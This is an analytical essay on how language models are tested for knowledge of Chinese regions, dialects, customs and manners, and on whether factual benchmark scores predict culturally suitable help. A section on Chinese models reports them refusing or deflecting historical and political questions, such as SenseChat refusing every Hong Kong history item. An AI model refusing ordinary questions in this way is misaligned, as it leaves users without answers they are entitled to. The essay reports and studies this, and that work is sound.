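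The two models scored about the same on the mainland questions, so the Chinese company's model had no measurable advantage on the mainland's own expressions. It would have been the worse choice for a Chinese speaker in Singapore. SEA-LION, a model designed for Southeast Asia, scored only 36.9% on Singapore, compared with 74.2% on Taiwan. Its 8.5% on Hong Kong was barely better than guessing.

### Words or customs?

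RegioZH tests language more than culture. Zheng and colleagues say it measures "regional lexical reasoning", and they wrote the questions around local expressions. Only 155 of the 2,607 questions (6%) fall under culture, history and identity. Another 350 are about daily social life and 266 are about food, but answering even these correctly usually depends on knowing what a phrase means.

Zheng and colleagues had a panel of three models classify the mistakes made by three other models. Misunderstood local terms accounted for 52% to 67% of the mistakes, and missing social or cultural knowledge for 18% to 31%. The panel agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample, so these shares are approximate.

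The distinction between vocabulary and cultural knowledge isn't always clear. *Kopi po* is weak coffee in Singapore and Malaysia, and Qwen3-30B treated it as strong black coffee. This is a vocabulary mistake, but most people learn the term by ordering coffee, so someone who knows it probably knows something about coffee shops. A mistake by Ministral-3-14B, a French model, had little to do with vocabulary. The model correctly treated Hong Kong's subsidized Home Ownership Scheme flats as cheaper than private ones, but it rejected sensible replies about the application forms and the ballot because it lacked information about how people get these flats.

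Even on mainland questions, knowing the local terms wasn't always enough. When the Chinese model GLM-4-32B answered one wrong, it still explained the terms correctly about half the time. These questions contain nearly three local terms on average, and the model may have understood each one but not what the speaker meant by them together.

The first scores also understate what the models can do. When five of them were retested with instructions that called them experts on the region in question, their scores rose by an average of almost four points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, and about one point for the mainland. The new instructions named the region, which the original ones did not, so part of the original difficulty may have been working out where the speaker came from.

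A good RegioZH score is evidence that a model understands how people in a place talk, but only weak evidence that it knows their festivals or family customs. A model could easily learn those customs from an encyclopedia and still misunderstand a coffee order.

### Tests made in Taiwan and Hong Kong

TMMLU+ has 22,690 four-option questions in 66 subjects, mostly from Taiwanese public exams between 1998 and 2023. Some questions are specific to Taiwan, including those in the sections on Taiwanese Hokkien and the culture of the island's indigenous peoples. One is about where a typhoon has to be for a hot, dry wind to reach Taitung, on the east coast. But as with C-Eval, much of the test would suit any country, and only 9% of the scored questions are in the humanities, so the average score is a poor guide to what a model knows about Taiwan.

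In the published scores, which are from 2024, Qwen-72B led with 64.3%, ahead of GPT-4 with 60.3%, when the models saw no worked examples. On the 44 subjects with human results, exam takers averaged 68.2% and Qwen-72B averaged 62.1%. The gap was much wider in the humanities, at 69.5% to 52.1%.

Models built for Taiwan did worse than models built for the mainland. Taiwan-LLM-13B scored 21.3%, below the chance level of 25%, so it probably gave many answers in a form that the software couldn't read. A fairer comparison is between Breeze-7B, another Taiwanese model, and Qwen-7B, which is the same size. Breeze-7B scored 36.1% and Qwen-7B 40.0%, a gap too small to support Tam and colleagues' claim that the mainland models led by 19% or more. Converting the questions to simplified characters raised the Qwen models' scores by only a point or two, so the traditional script was not much of an obstacle.

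*Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (2024) covers 37 subjects and groups questions with specifically Taiwanese answers separately, which is more useful for judging local knowledge. The earlier suite in *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* (2023) was based on English datasets, so it has the usual weakness of translated tests.

*HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes 277 questions meant to test what people pick up by growing up in Hong Kong and often don't learn at school. They cover food, history and landmarks, expressions, daily life, and local geography. The rest of the benchmark includes Hong Kong exams and a Cantonese translation of MMLU.

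| Section | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 81.7% | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| History and landmarks | 73.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Expressions | 85.8% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| Life in Hong Kong | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Local geography | 53.0% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Average | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.7% |

By 2024, the best models matched people on average but had different strengths. They did better than people on landmarks and geography, which anyone can look up, and worse on expressions. Cheng and colleagues think models do well where Wikipedia covers Hong Kong. Only two of the 23 models correctly answered a question about the origin of Demae Itcho, an instant noodle sold in Hong Kong, compared with 94% of people. Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers, so most of the models must have shared a wrong idea, perhaps because the brand is Japanese.

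A test in Cantonese isn't necessarily about Hong Kong. Cheng and colleagues criticize an earlier Cantonese benchmark that combines translations of three English datasets with mainland exam questions from CMMLU. That benchmark also has a separate set of translated sentences, one of which uses the wrong word for "years" in a little girl's age. *CantoNLU* (2025) tests Cantonese vocabulary and grammar rather than culture.

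### Groups within China

CMMLU has a subject on ethnology, the study of ethnic groups, and TMMLU+ has one on Taiwan's indigenous peoples. RegioZH and HKCanto-Eval have no category for minorities, rural life or social class. CHARM's seven areas are subjects like geography and entertainment rather than groups of people. FoodieQA includes dishes from Xinjiang and Mongolian cooking. But the overall score on any of these tests wouldn't show whether a model knows far less about a Uyghur wedding or a village in Gansu than about office life in Shanghai.

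Adding questions about minorities would help only if people from those minorities wrote them. The standard answer to "Which people celebrate the Water-Splashing Festival?" is the Dai of Yunnan, which a Han student can learn from a textbook. A Dai writer might instead ask what a family does on the morning of the festival, or which parts of it are mainly for tourists.

The mainland questions in RegioZH reflect a rather young and online population, with topics such as livestream shopping and video games. Of these questions, 26% fall under technology, gaming and the internet or entertainment, media and sports, compared with 7% to 15% for the other four places. A retired farmer in Henan could well score lower than GPT-5.1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their writers may have favored urban expressions or those of one generation.

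HKCanto-Eval has a similar bias for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues tested the 244 questions in the first four sections on 30 volunteers aged 20 to 50 and excluded any that fewer than 40% answered correctly. This filter removes obscure trivia, but also things that mainly older people know. Cheng and colleagues concede that the test may underrepresent traditional practices.

### What Chinese models won't discuss

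SenseChat, a model that the Chinese company SenseTime made for Cantonese speakers, refused to answer any of HKCanto-Eval's questions on history and landmarks when it also received worked examples. The examples included the name of John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive. Cheng and colleagues left that section out of SenseChat's average, which came to 77.4%, almost the highest in the test. If they had counted the refusals as wrong answers, the average would have been

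(87.0 + 0 + 79.6 + 78.6 + 64.3) / 5 = 61.9%

and SenseChat would have been near the middle of the table. Neither figure says how much Hong Kong history the model knows.

Chinese regulations require companies to restrict AI output that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They must also register a service with the government before launching it, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

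Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026) compared nine Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and were more often inaccurate. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply weaker. But the questions date from June 2023 and cover politics in general, so these aren't refusal rates for history, and newer models may behave differently.

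Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a better control, giving ten models identical political requests and changing only the setting. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented country, so general caution can't explain the difference. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organize than to whether it criticized the government, and they often refused to help even with peaceful demonstrations supporting it. The overall gap between Chinese and American models was less reliable because it depended on which models were compared. Most of the requests were for help with political activity, though, so models that refused them might still answer questions about past protests, such as a march in 1919.

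Counting refusals can also be misleading. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some answers classed as refusals came from models that said they didn't know the politician. Other models avoid a subject without refusing, and their answers may look complete to someone who doesn't know what is missing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Chinese-language requests more often led to deflection instead of outright refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that can read images.

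Models from outside China aren't neutral sources on its politics either. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Testing a model in only one of the two languages would miss this difference.

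### Official answers and missing questions

The cultural tests mostly avoid political history. Cheng and colleagues excluded political topics from HKCanto-Eval's cultural questions, and Jang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to drop facts that were mainly about modern policy. CTM and ProHist-Bench cover little after 1912. C-Eval, however, includes subjects such as modern Chinese history and Mao Zedong Thought. It would be useful to know how many questions in C-Eval and CMMLU concern the famine of 1959–61, the Cultural Revolution or the 1989 protests, and which answers are marked correct.

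In an exam-based test, the correct answers come from the examiners' key, which usually follows the official curriculum. In 2017, China's education ministry told schools to date the war against Japan from 1931 instead of 1937, so its official length went from eight years to fourteen. Mainland exams from 2015 and 2019 could therefore have different answer keys for a question about how long the war lasted. A model that answers "eight" may know the history well but not the dates in the current textbook.

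Researchers who write new questions often check them against Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, as Chinese SimpleQA and RegioZH did. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, and Baidu Baike has to comply with Chinese censorship, so the two may give very different accounts of a sensitive event. RegioZH required its writers to drop an expression if their sources conflicted, and Chinese SimpleQA required a single, permanent answer. These rules make marking easier, but they also tend to remove disputed events, even when nobody intends to avoid politics.

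A model can get a high history score and still refuse to discuss parts of Chinese history. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.9% on CMMLU's Chinese history questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted the same model to comment on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's online service, which in at least one case returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The block may be in the service rather than the model, but the user gets no answer either way. Either CMMLU has few questions on such topics, or the model can answer them when it only has to pick a letter.

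*R1dacted* (2025) used one model to write 30 questions an ordinary person might ask about each sensitive topic, and another to judge whether each answer was censored. A history test could fill the gap by doing the same with events from the past century and reporting refusals separately from mistakes. Historians would also need to check the answers for omissions, because a model judge with the same gaps would miss them.

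### Who writes the questions

Students, examiners, researchers' friends, paid annotators and language models have all written questions for Chinese tests. The researchers' colleagues and relatives wrote most of the cultural questions in HKCanto-Eval, which Cheng et al. list as a possible source of bias. For PULSE, GPT-5.5 chose the Chinese facts and wrote the questions about them. Jang et al. made a few corrections but say that neither native speakers nor cultural experts validated the results. FoodieQA instead relied on people who knew the food of their home regions.

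RegioZH had 15 writers, three for each place. Eight earned 1,200 Singapore dollars a month and one earned a dollar per question. The other six worked for free, although the paper also says that all the writers received competitive pay. Three people can't represent all of mainland China, and people who can afford to write questions for free may not be typical.

The writers had to confirm every expression in a published source and, under their guidelines, could not rely on intuition: "When in doubt, leave it out." This prevents mistakes but also excludes slang that a writer uses every day if no dictionary, newspaper or encyclopedia has recorded it, even though knowing such slang is a good reason to hire local writers.

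Three experts in Chinese linguistics then voted to keep, revise or remove each question. They agreed about 88% of the time and discussed the rest. Of the 2,750 questions, 143 were left out of the final test. Part of the experts' job was to check that each question had a clear answer. If people in Penang and Kuala Lumpur use a word differently, a question about it would probably fail that check, and the finished test would make Malaysia look more uniform than it is.

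The alternative is to report the disagreement. HKCanto-Eval's 30 volunteers answered all 244 questions they received, so the researchers could have published the share who chose each option, broken down by age. A model could then earn credit for knowing that opinion is divided. Instead, the test has one right answer per question, and because the cutoff was 40%, a question could stay in even if most volunteers disagreed with the key. That is fine for a question about where a landmark is, since most people can be wrong about it, but it makes less sense for a question about what people in Hong Kong usually do.

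## Do factual scores predict culturally apt answers?

A model could correctly answer a quiz question about why a clock is a bad gift in China, yet still suggest one to someone who asks what to bring when meeting a colleague's parents there. Clocks are a bad choice because the Chinese for "give a clock" sounds the same as a phrase for attending a dying parent.

The question has two parts. The first is whether models that score higher on facts about China also give better help with habits, manners and unstated meanings. The second is whether a single model applies the customs it can describe. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, since a stronger model may beat a weaker one at both facts and manners while failing to apply many of the customs it can describe.

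### Asking residents what they do

Knowing people's everyday habits is closer to knowing how to behave than knowing a dynasty's dates. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on daily life in 16 countries and regions, including China. Its 500 questions cover food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. The questions are the same for every country, and the answers come from native speakers who had spent over half their lives there.

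Normally five people answered each question, giving up to three answers each. A model gets credit for matching any of them, so if three people say fruit, one says milk and one says biscuits, all three answers count. This suits the subject, because people often disagree about what is usual. Across all countries, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five on average. But five people are a small sample of China, and the marking software compares words rather than meanings. The guidelines for a later extension treat "fruit" and "mango" as different answers, so a sensible reply can still be marked wrong.

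The benchmark also has an English multiple-choice version, with 1,929 questions about China. The correct option is the most common answer among residents, and the wrong options are mostly answers from other countries. A model can therefore do well by recognizing which option sounds Chinese. Food and holidays make up 61% of these questions, while family and work, where manners matter most, make up only 10%.

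In the original short-answer results, models answered questions about China better in Chinese than in English, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored highest of the 16 models in Chinese. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the test to more places, including Taiwan and Singapore, for a competition between research teams. The table gives short-answer scores for two ordinary models and the winning system.

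| System | Mainland, in Chinese | Mainland, in English | Taiwan, in Chinese | Singapore, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 63.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 | 76.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| king001 | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 78.0% |

On the 500 mainland questions in Chinese, Qwen3 led GPT-4.1 by nine, well within the margin of error. On Chinese SimpleQA's culture questions, the best Chinese model led GPT-4o by 22 points. A big lead in encyclopedia facts may therefore not carry over to questions about daily habits, though this is only a hint because the models and years differ.

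The score of 100% is almost certainly due to contamination. The king001 team's system retrieved passages from a cultural knowledge base and gave them to GPT-5.2. The mainland questions and answers had been public since 2024. Those for Taiwan and Singapore were new, and on them the system did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 alone. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models had trained on the public version. The answers could also have been in the documents the system searched.

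Another team, Pinetree, came third in the multiple-choice part with instructions to favor nationally prominent customs where regions differ. Such instructions help match an answer key, but a user in Guangzhou asking what to cook for the winter solstice needs the local custom.

### The iceberg

The iceberg theory of culture compares visible practices, such as festivals, to the tip of an iceberg, and the values that explain them to the part underwater. *CultureScope* uses this theory to divide culture into three layers: institutional norms (geography, festivals and regulations), behavioral patterns (habits and etiquette) and, at the deepest level, values and social structures. It splits these layers into 140 narrower dimensions, such as parking rules, opening gifts and parental care.

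The researchers used each dimension as a search term, and GPT-4o extracted statements about Chinese culture from the pages they found. A model then wrote about 11,200 questions in Chinese and as many in English. Some are about facts, and others are about the meaning of a custom, a stereotype to reject, or a situation that combines several customs. Human checkers approved over 99% of a sample, but they checked that the question, answer and source statement were consistent with each other, which doesn't show that people in China would agree with the answer.

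These are scores in Chinese for four of the models:

| Category | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography and customs | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| Regulation and policy | 89.0% | 84.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Choices and habits | 87.7% | 84.8% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| Social relationships | 89.6% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
| Values and beliefs | 93.4% | 93.4% | 81.6% | 79.0% |

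All 11 models and settings tested did better on values and beliefs than on regulation and policy, the opposite of what would be expected if deeper culture were harder for models. Models may have learned a lot about Chinese values, but the questions may also be easy to guess. One sample question, from the Spanish half of the test, is about why colleagues suggest coffee after a formal meeting. The options are to finalize decisions, build personal trust, discuss new opportunities or reduce stress. Someone who knows nothing about Spain would probably choose trust, which is the correct answer.

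A rough check of the published scores also shows that, on this test, a model's factual score predicts its score on habits very well. Across nine models, the correlation between scores on geography and customs and scores on choices and habits is 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This leaves out two weak models that failed most questions.

Comparing the two scores cannot settle whether factual scores predict culturally apt answers, because the same process produced both sets of questions. A model that reads Chinese badly or gives its answers in the wrong form will lose points on both. For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 58.6% overall in Chinese, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.1%. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to know that much less about China. Both categories also test whether a model can answer questions about China, not whether it can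 help a user.

The researchers also tried adding relevant cultural statements to the instructions. Adding only a few lowered scores, and models improved only when they received enough of them. If a lack of facts were the only problem, even one relevant fact should have helped a little.

### Symbols, layers and rankings

Unstated meanings often depend on symbols. A bat on a Chinese vase stands for good fortune because the Chinese words for the two sound alike, but a foreign buyer is unlikely to guess this. *CCU-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 3,029 questions about meanings of this general kind in China, Japan and Mexico. The models had to understand a symbol within one culture, match it with a counterpart in another, and notice when the two cultures conflict.

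The average score was 57.8%, and matching symbols across cultures was the hardest part. The average covers all three countries, so it doesn't measure how well models understand Chinese symbols. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to missing cultural knowledge, misjudged intentions and weak reasoning about conflicts between cultures, and rule out simple failures to follow instructions. More facts would help with the missing knowledge but not necessarily with the other two problems.

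*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same models lead at each of three layers of cultural depth. It has 182,300 items in 26 languages. The general layer includes knowledge, reading, translation, mathematics and conversation. The cross-cultural layer covers things that many cultures share but treat differently, such as dragons, which are usually monsters in the West and lucky in China. The monocultural layer covers things specific to one culture, such as *chunyun*, the travel rush at Chinese New Year.

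They ranked 23 models on each layer. Four of them show how much the order could change:

| Model | General | Cross-cultural | Monocultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1st | 1st | 8th |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 2nd | 14th | 6th |
| Qwen3-235B | 9th | 11th | 1st |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15th | 16th | 4th |

To compare whole rankings, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

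where *d* is the number of places a model moves between two rankings and *n* is the number of models. The general ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the cross-cultural one and 0.61 with the monocultural one. With 23 models, 0.74 corresponds to a typical move of about five places and 0.61 to about six.

Liu and colleagues conclude that general ability carries over less well to deeper culture, but the difference between five places and six is small enough to be chance. The monocultural layer consists of CultureScope's Chinese and Spanish questions, on which the median model already scores about 90%, so a few questions can move a model several places. Because the general layer includes mathematics and translation, neither correlation relates knowledge of facts about China to suitable behavior there.

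GaoYao's cross-cultural layer also includes a harder version of BLEnD's multiple-choice test, for which Liu and colleagues reworded the questions and added more plausible wrong answers. On the 16 original cultures, GPT-5 fell from 78.5% to 70.4% and Qwen3-235B from 72.6% to 68.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had outscored Qwen3-235B on the original test, with 78.1%, but fell to 57.3%. Liu and colleagues think it had been relying on surface clues such as keywords. It may also have seen the public questions in training, which would help less once they were reworded. In either case, its original score was a poor measure of its knowledge of everyday life.

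### Fortune-telling: knowing the rules and judging a case

The test of bazi fortune-telling separates knowing rules from applying them more clearly. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* gave six models from 2026 four-option questions about the rules and case questions about a person's birth chart. Bazi has no proven power to predict anything, but it has rules that a model can learn and that a customer would expect a fortune-teller to apply.

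| Model | Theory | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 86.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 55.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.6% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 71.3% | 51.9% |

MiniMax-M3 came last on both theory and case questions, so the theory score identifies the weakest model. It is much less useful for choosing among the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were level on theory, but DeepSeek was six to seven points behind the other two on cases. With 1,038 case questions, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

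The gap between theory and case scores is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 1,500 questions of each kind and removed 508 in total, nearly all of which every model had answered correctly. Of those, 462 were case questions and only 46 were theory questions, so the remaining case questions were much harder than the original ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap was 16 points on the original questions and 30 on the final set.

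Another 464 of the final case questions concern what actually happened to the person, according to the book the chart came from. Even a model that applied the rules perfectly couldn't reliably answer these. On the other 574, which are about interpreting the rules, models scored 57% to 66%, still well below their theory scores.

In the case questions, models averaged 85% on luck periods, but 38% on family relations and 37% on careers. The rules may leave the most room for judgment on family relations and careers. The answer key may also be least reliable on those topics, because models wrote and checked the answers, and four modern books supplied nearly all the case questions. A fortune-teller from another school might well reject some of the answers.

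Extended reasoning didn't close the gap. On the original questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 12 points higher on theory with extended reasoning, but only about one point higher on cases.

### When a model knows a custom and ignores it

Research on India gives more direct evidence that models don't always use facts they can give when asked. In *TALES* (2025), models wrote stories set in India that misrepresented its culture. When asked separate questions in English about that kind of cultural knowledge, they answered 77% correctly on average. So if a story describes a wedding custom wrongly, that doesn't show that the model would get a question about the custom wrong.

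*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) compares what models know about customs with how respectfully they answer related requests. Models did not give consistently more respectful answers for countries they knew more about, and the study concludes that respectful behavior doesn't rest on cultural knowledge. However, although the respect scores varied widely, the knowledge scores were close together, which makes a real relationship hard to detect. The comparison is also between countries, so it can't show whether the model that knows most about China is the most respectful to people there.

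Models may also be less accurate about manners than about facts. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares four models' judgments of everyday behavior with people's judgments in different societies. Depending on the model, the correlation between the two was below 0.30 in 49% to 66% of the situations. Models did better on behavior people find vulgar than on behavior they find inconsiderate. Perhaps people write more openly about vulgarity, while what counts as considerate depends on who is involved.

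### How a norm becomes trivia

Critics who see culture as something people make in their dealings with each other may object to tests of manners because a model can memorize a norm like any other fact once researchers write it down as a statement with one correct answer. CultureScope's list includes wearing shoes indoors, seating guests, leaving food on the plate and eating with the right hand. It has 18 dimensions about business meetings but only four about family dynamics. The selection would suit a guidebook for foreign executives, and one of the sources is an Australian website that explains other cultures.

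The paper's opening example has the same weakness. A health chatbot suggests a nursing home for a Chinese user's elderly parent, and the user is offended because the advice ignores filial piety, the duty to care for one's parents. Some users would be offended, but others live far from their parents and have already agreed with them on a home. A model that has learned never to suggest nursing homes to Chinese people would pass the test but wouldn't help those users. A better answer might start by asking what the parent wants.

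Trivia about manners is still useful. A visitor who doesn't know that clocks are a taboo gift in China may embarrass everyone, however sensitive they are to the mood in the room. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that their use of "culture" is narrower than anthropology's, and defend using national borders and fixed topics as a practical choice.

*The Culture Within* (2026) goes beyond direct questions by placing norms in 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. In one, the model decides whether a host should open a gift right away or later. Different versions of the test give the model the country, a relevant value, the correct norm or a false one. The model either chooses between two options or answers freely. If it answers wrongly when given only the country but correctly when given the norm, it probably hadn't learned the norm or failed to retrieve it. If it still answers wrongly when given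 the norm, the problem is in applying it. If it follows the false norm as well as the correct one, it is just following whatever the prompt says.

### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies compares models' factual scores with how people in China rated the models' help. The closest result is the correlation between CMMLU scores and Chatbot Arena votes on Chinese-language answers. But these voters may live outside China, and they vote on answers about programming as well as gift-giving, so a model could win votes with clear writing and correct code.

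A better study would start with requests from people in different provinces and age groups. Someone might want to turn down a manager's dinner invitation, write a toast for a grandfather's eightieth birthday or choose a present for a teacher. The requests should not mention the customs involved. People similar in age and background to the person asking would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would also say whether they would use each answer themselves. The researchers would report how often the judges disagreed.

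In separate conversations, the models would answer direct questions about the same customs, as in CHARM's paired questions. They would also need to handle ordinary requests with no particular connection to China, to measure general ability. Otherwise the strongest models could come first on everything and create a misleading link between facts and manners. The standard correction is the partial correlation,

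(r_FA − r_FG × r_AG) / √((1 − r_FG²)(1 − r_AG²))

where F is the factual score, A is the rating for apt answers and G is general ability. Suppose facts and apt answers had a correlation of 0.7, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. Then

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17

so most of the apparent link would come from general ability.

The correlation is also hard to estimate precisely from a small number of models. With 23 models, as in GaoYao, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.8. Someone choosing a model could rely on factual scores if the true correlation were near 0.8, but not if it were near 0.25.

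Comparing answers within each model would avoid this problem, because one model can handle hundreds of requests. Researchers would compare the ratings for requests where the model knew all the relevant customs with the ratings for those where it didn't. The two groups would need to be similarly difficult, since obscure customs may also be harder to handle well. If people accepted 80% of the answers when the model knew the customs and 50% when it didn't, learning more facts would probably make the model more helpful. If the figures were 80% and 78%, developers would do better to work on something else.
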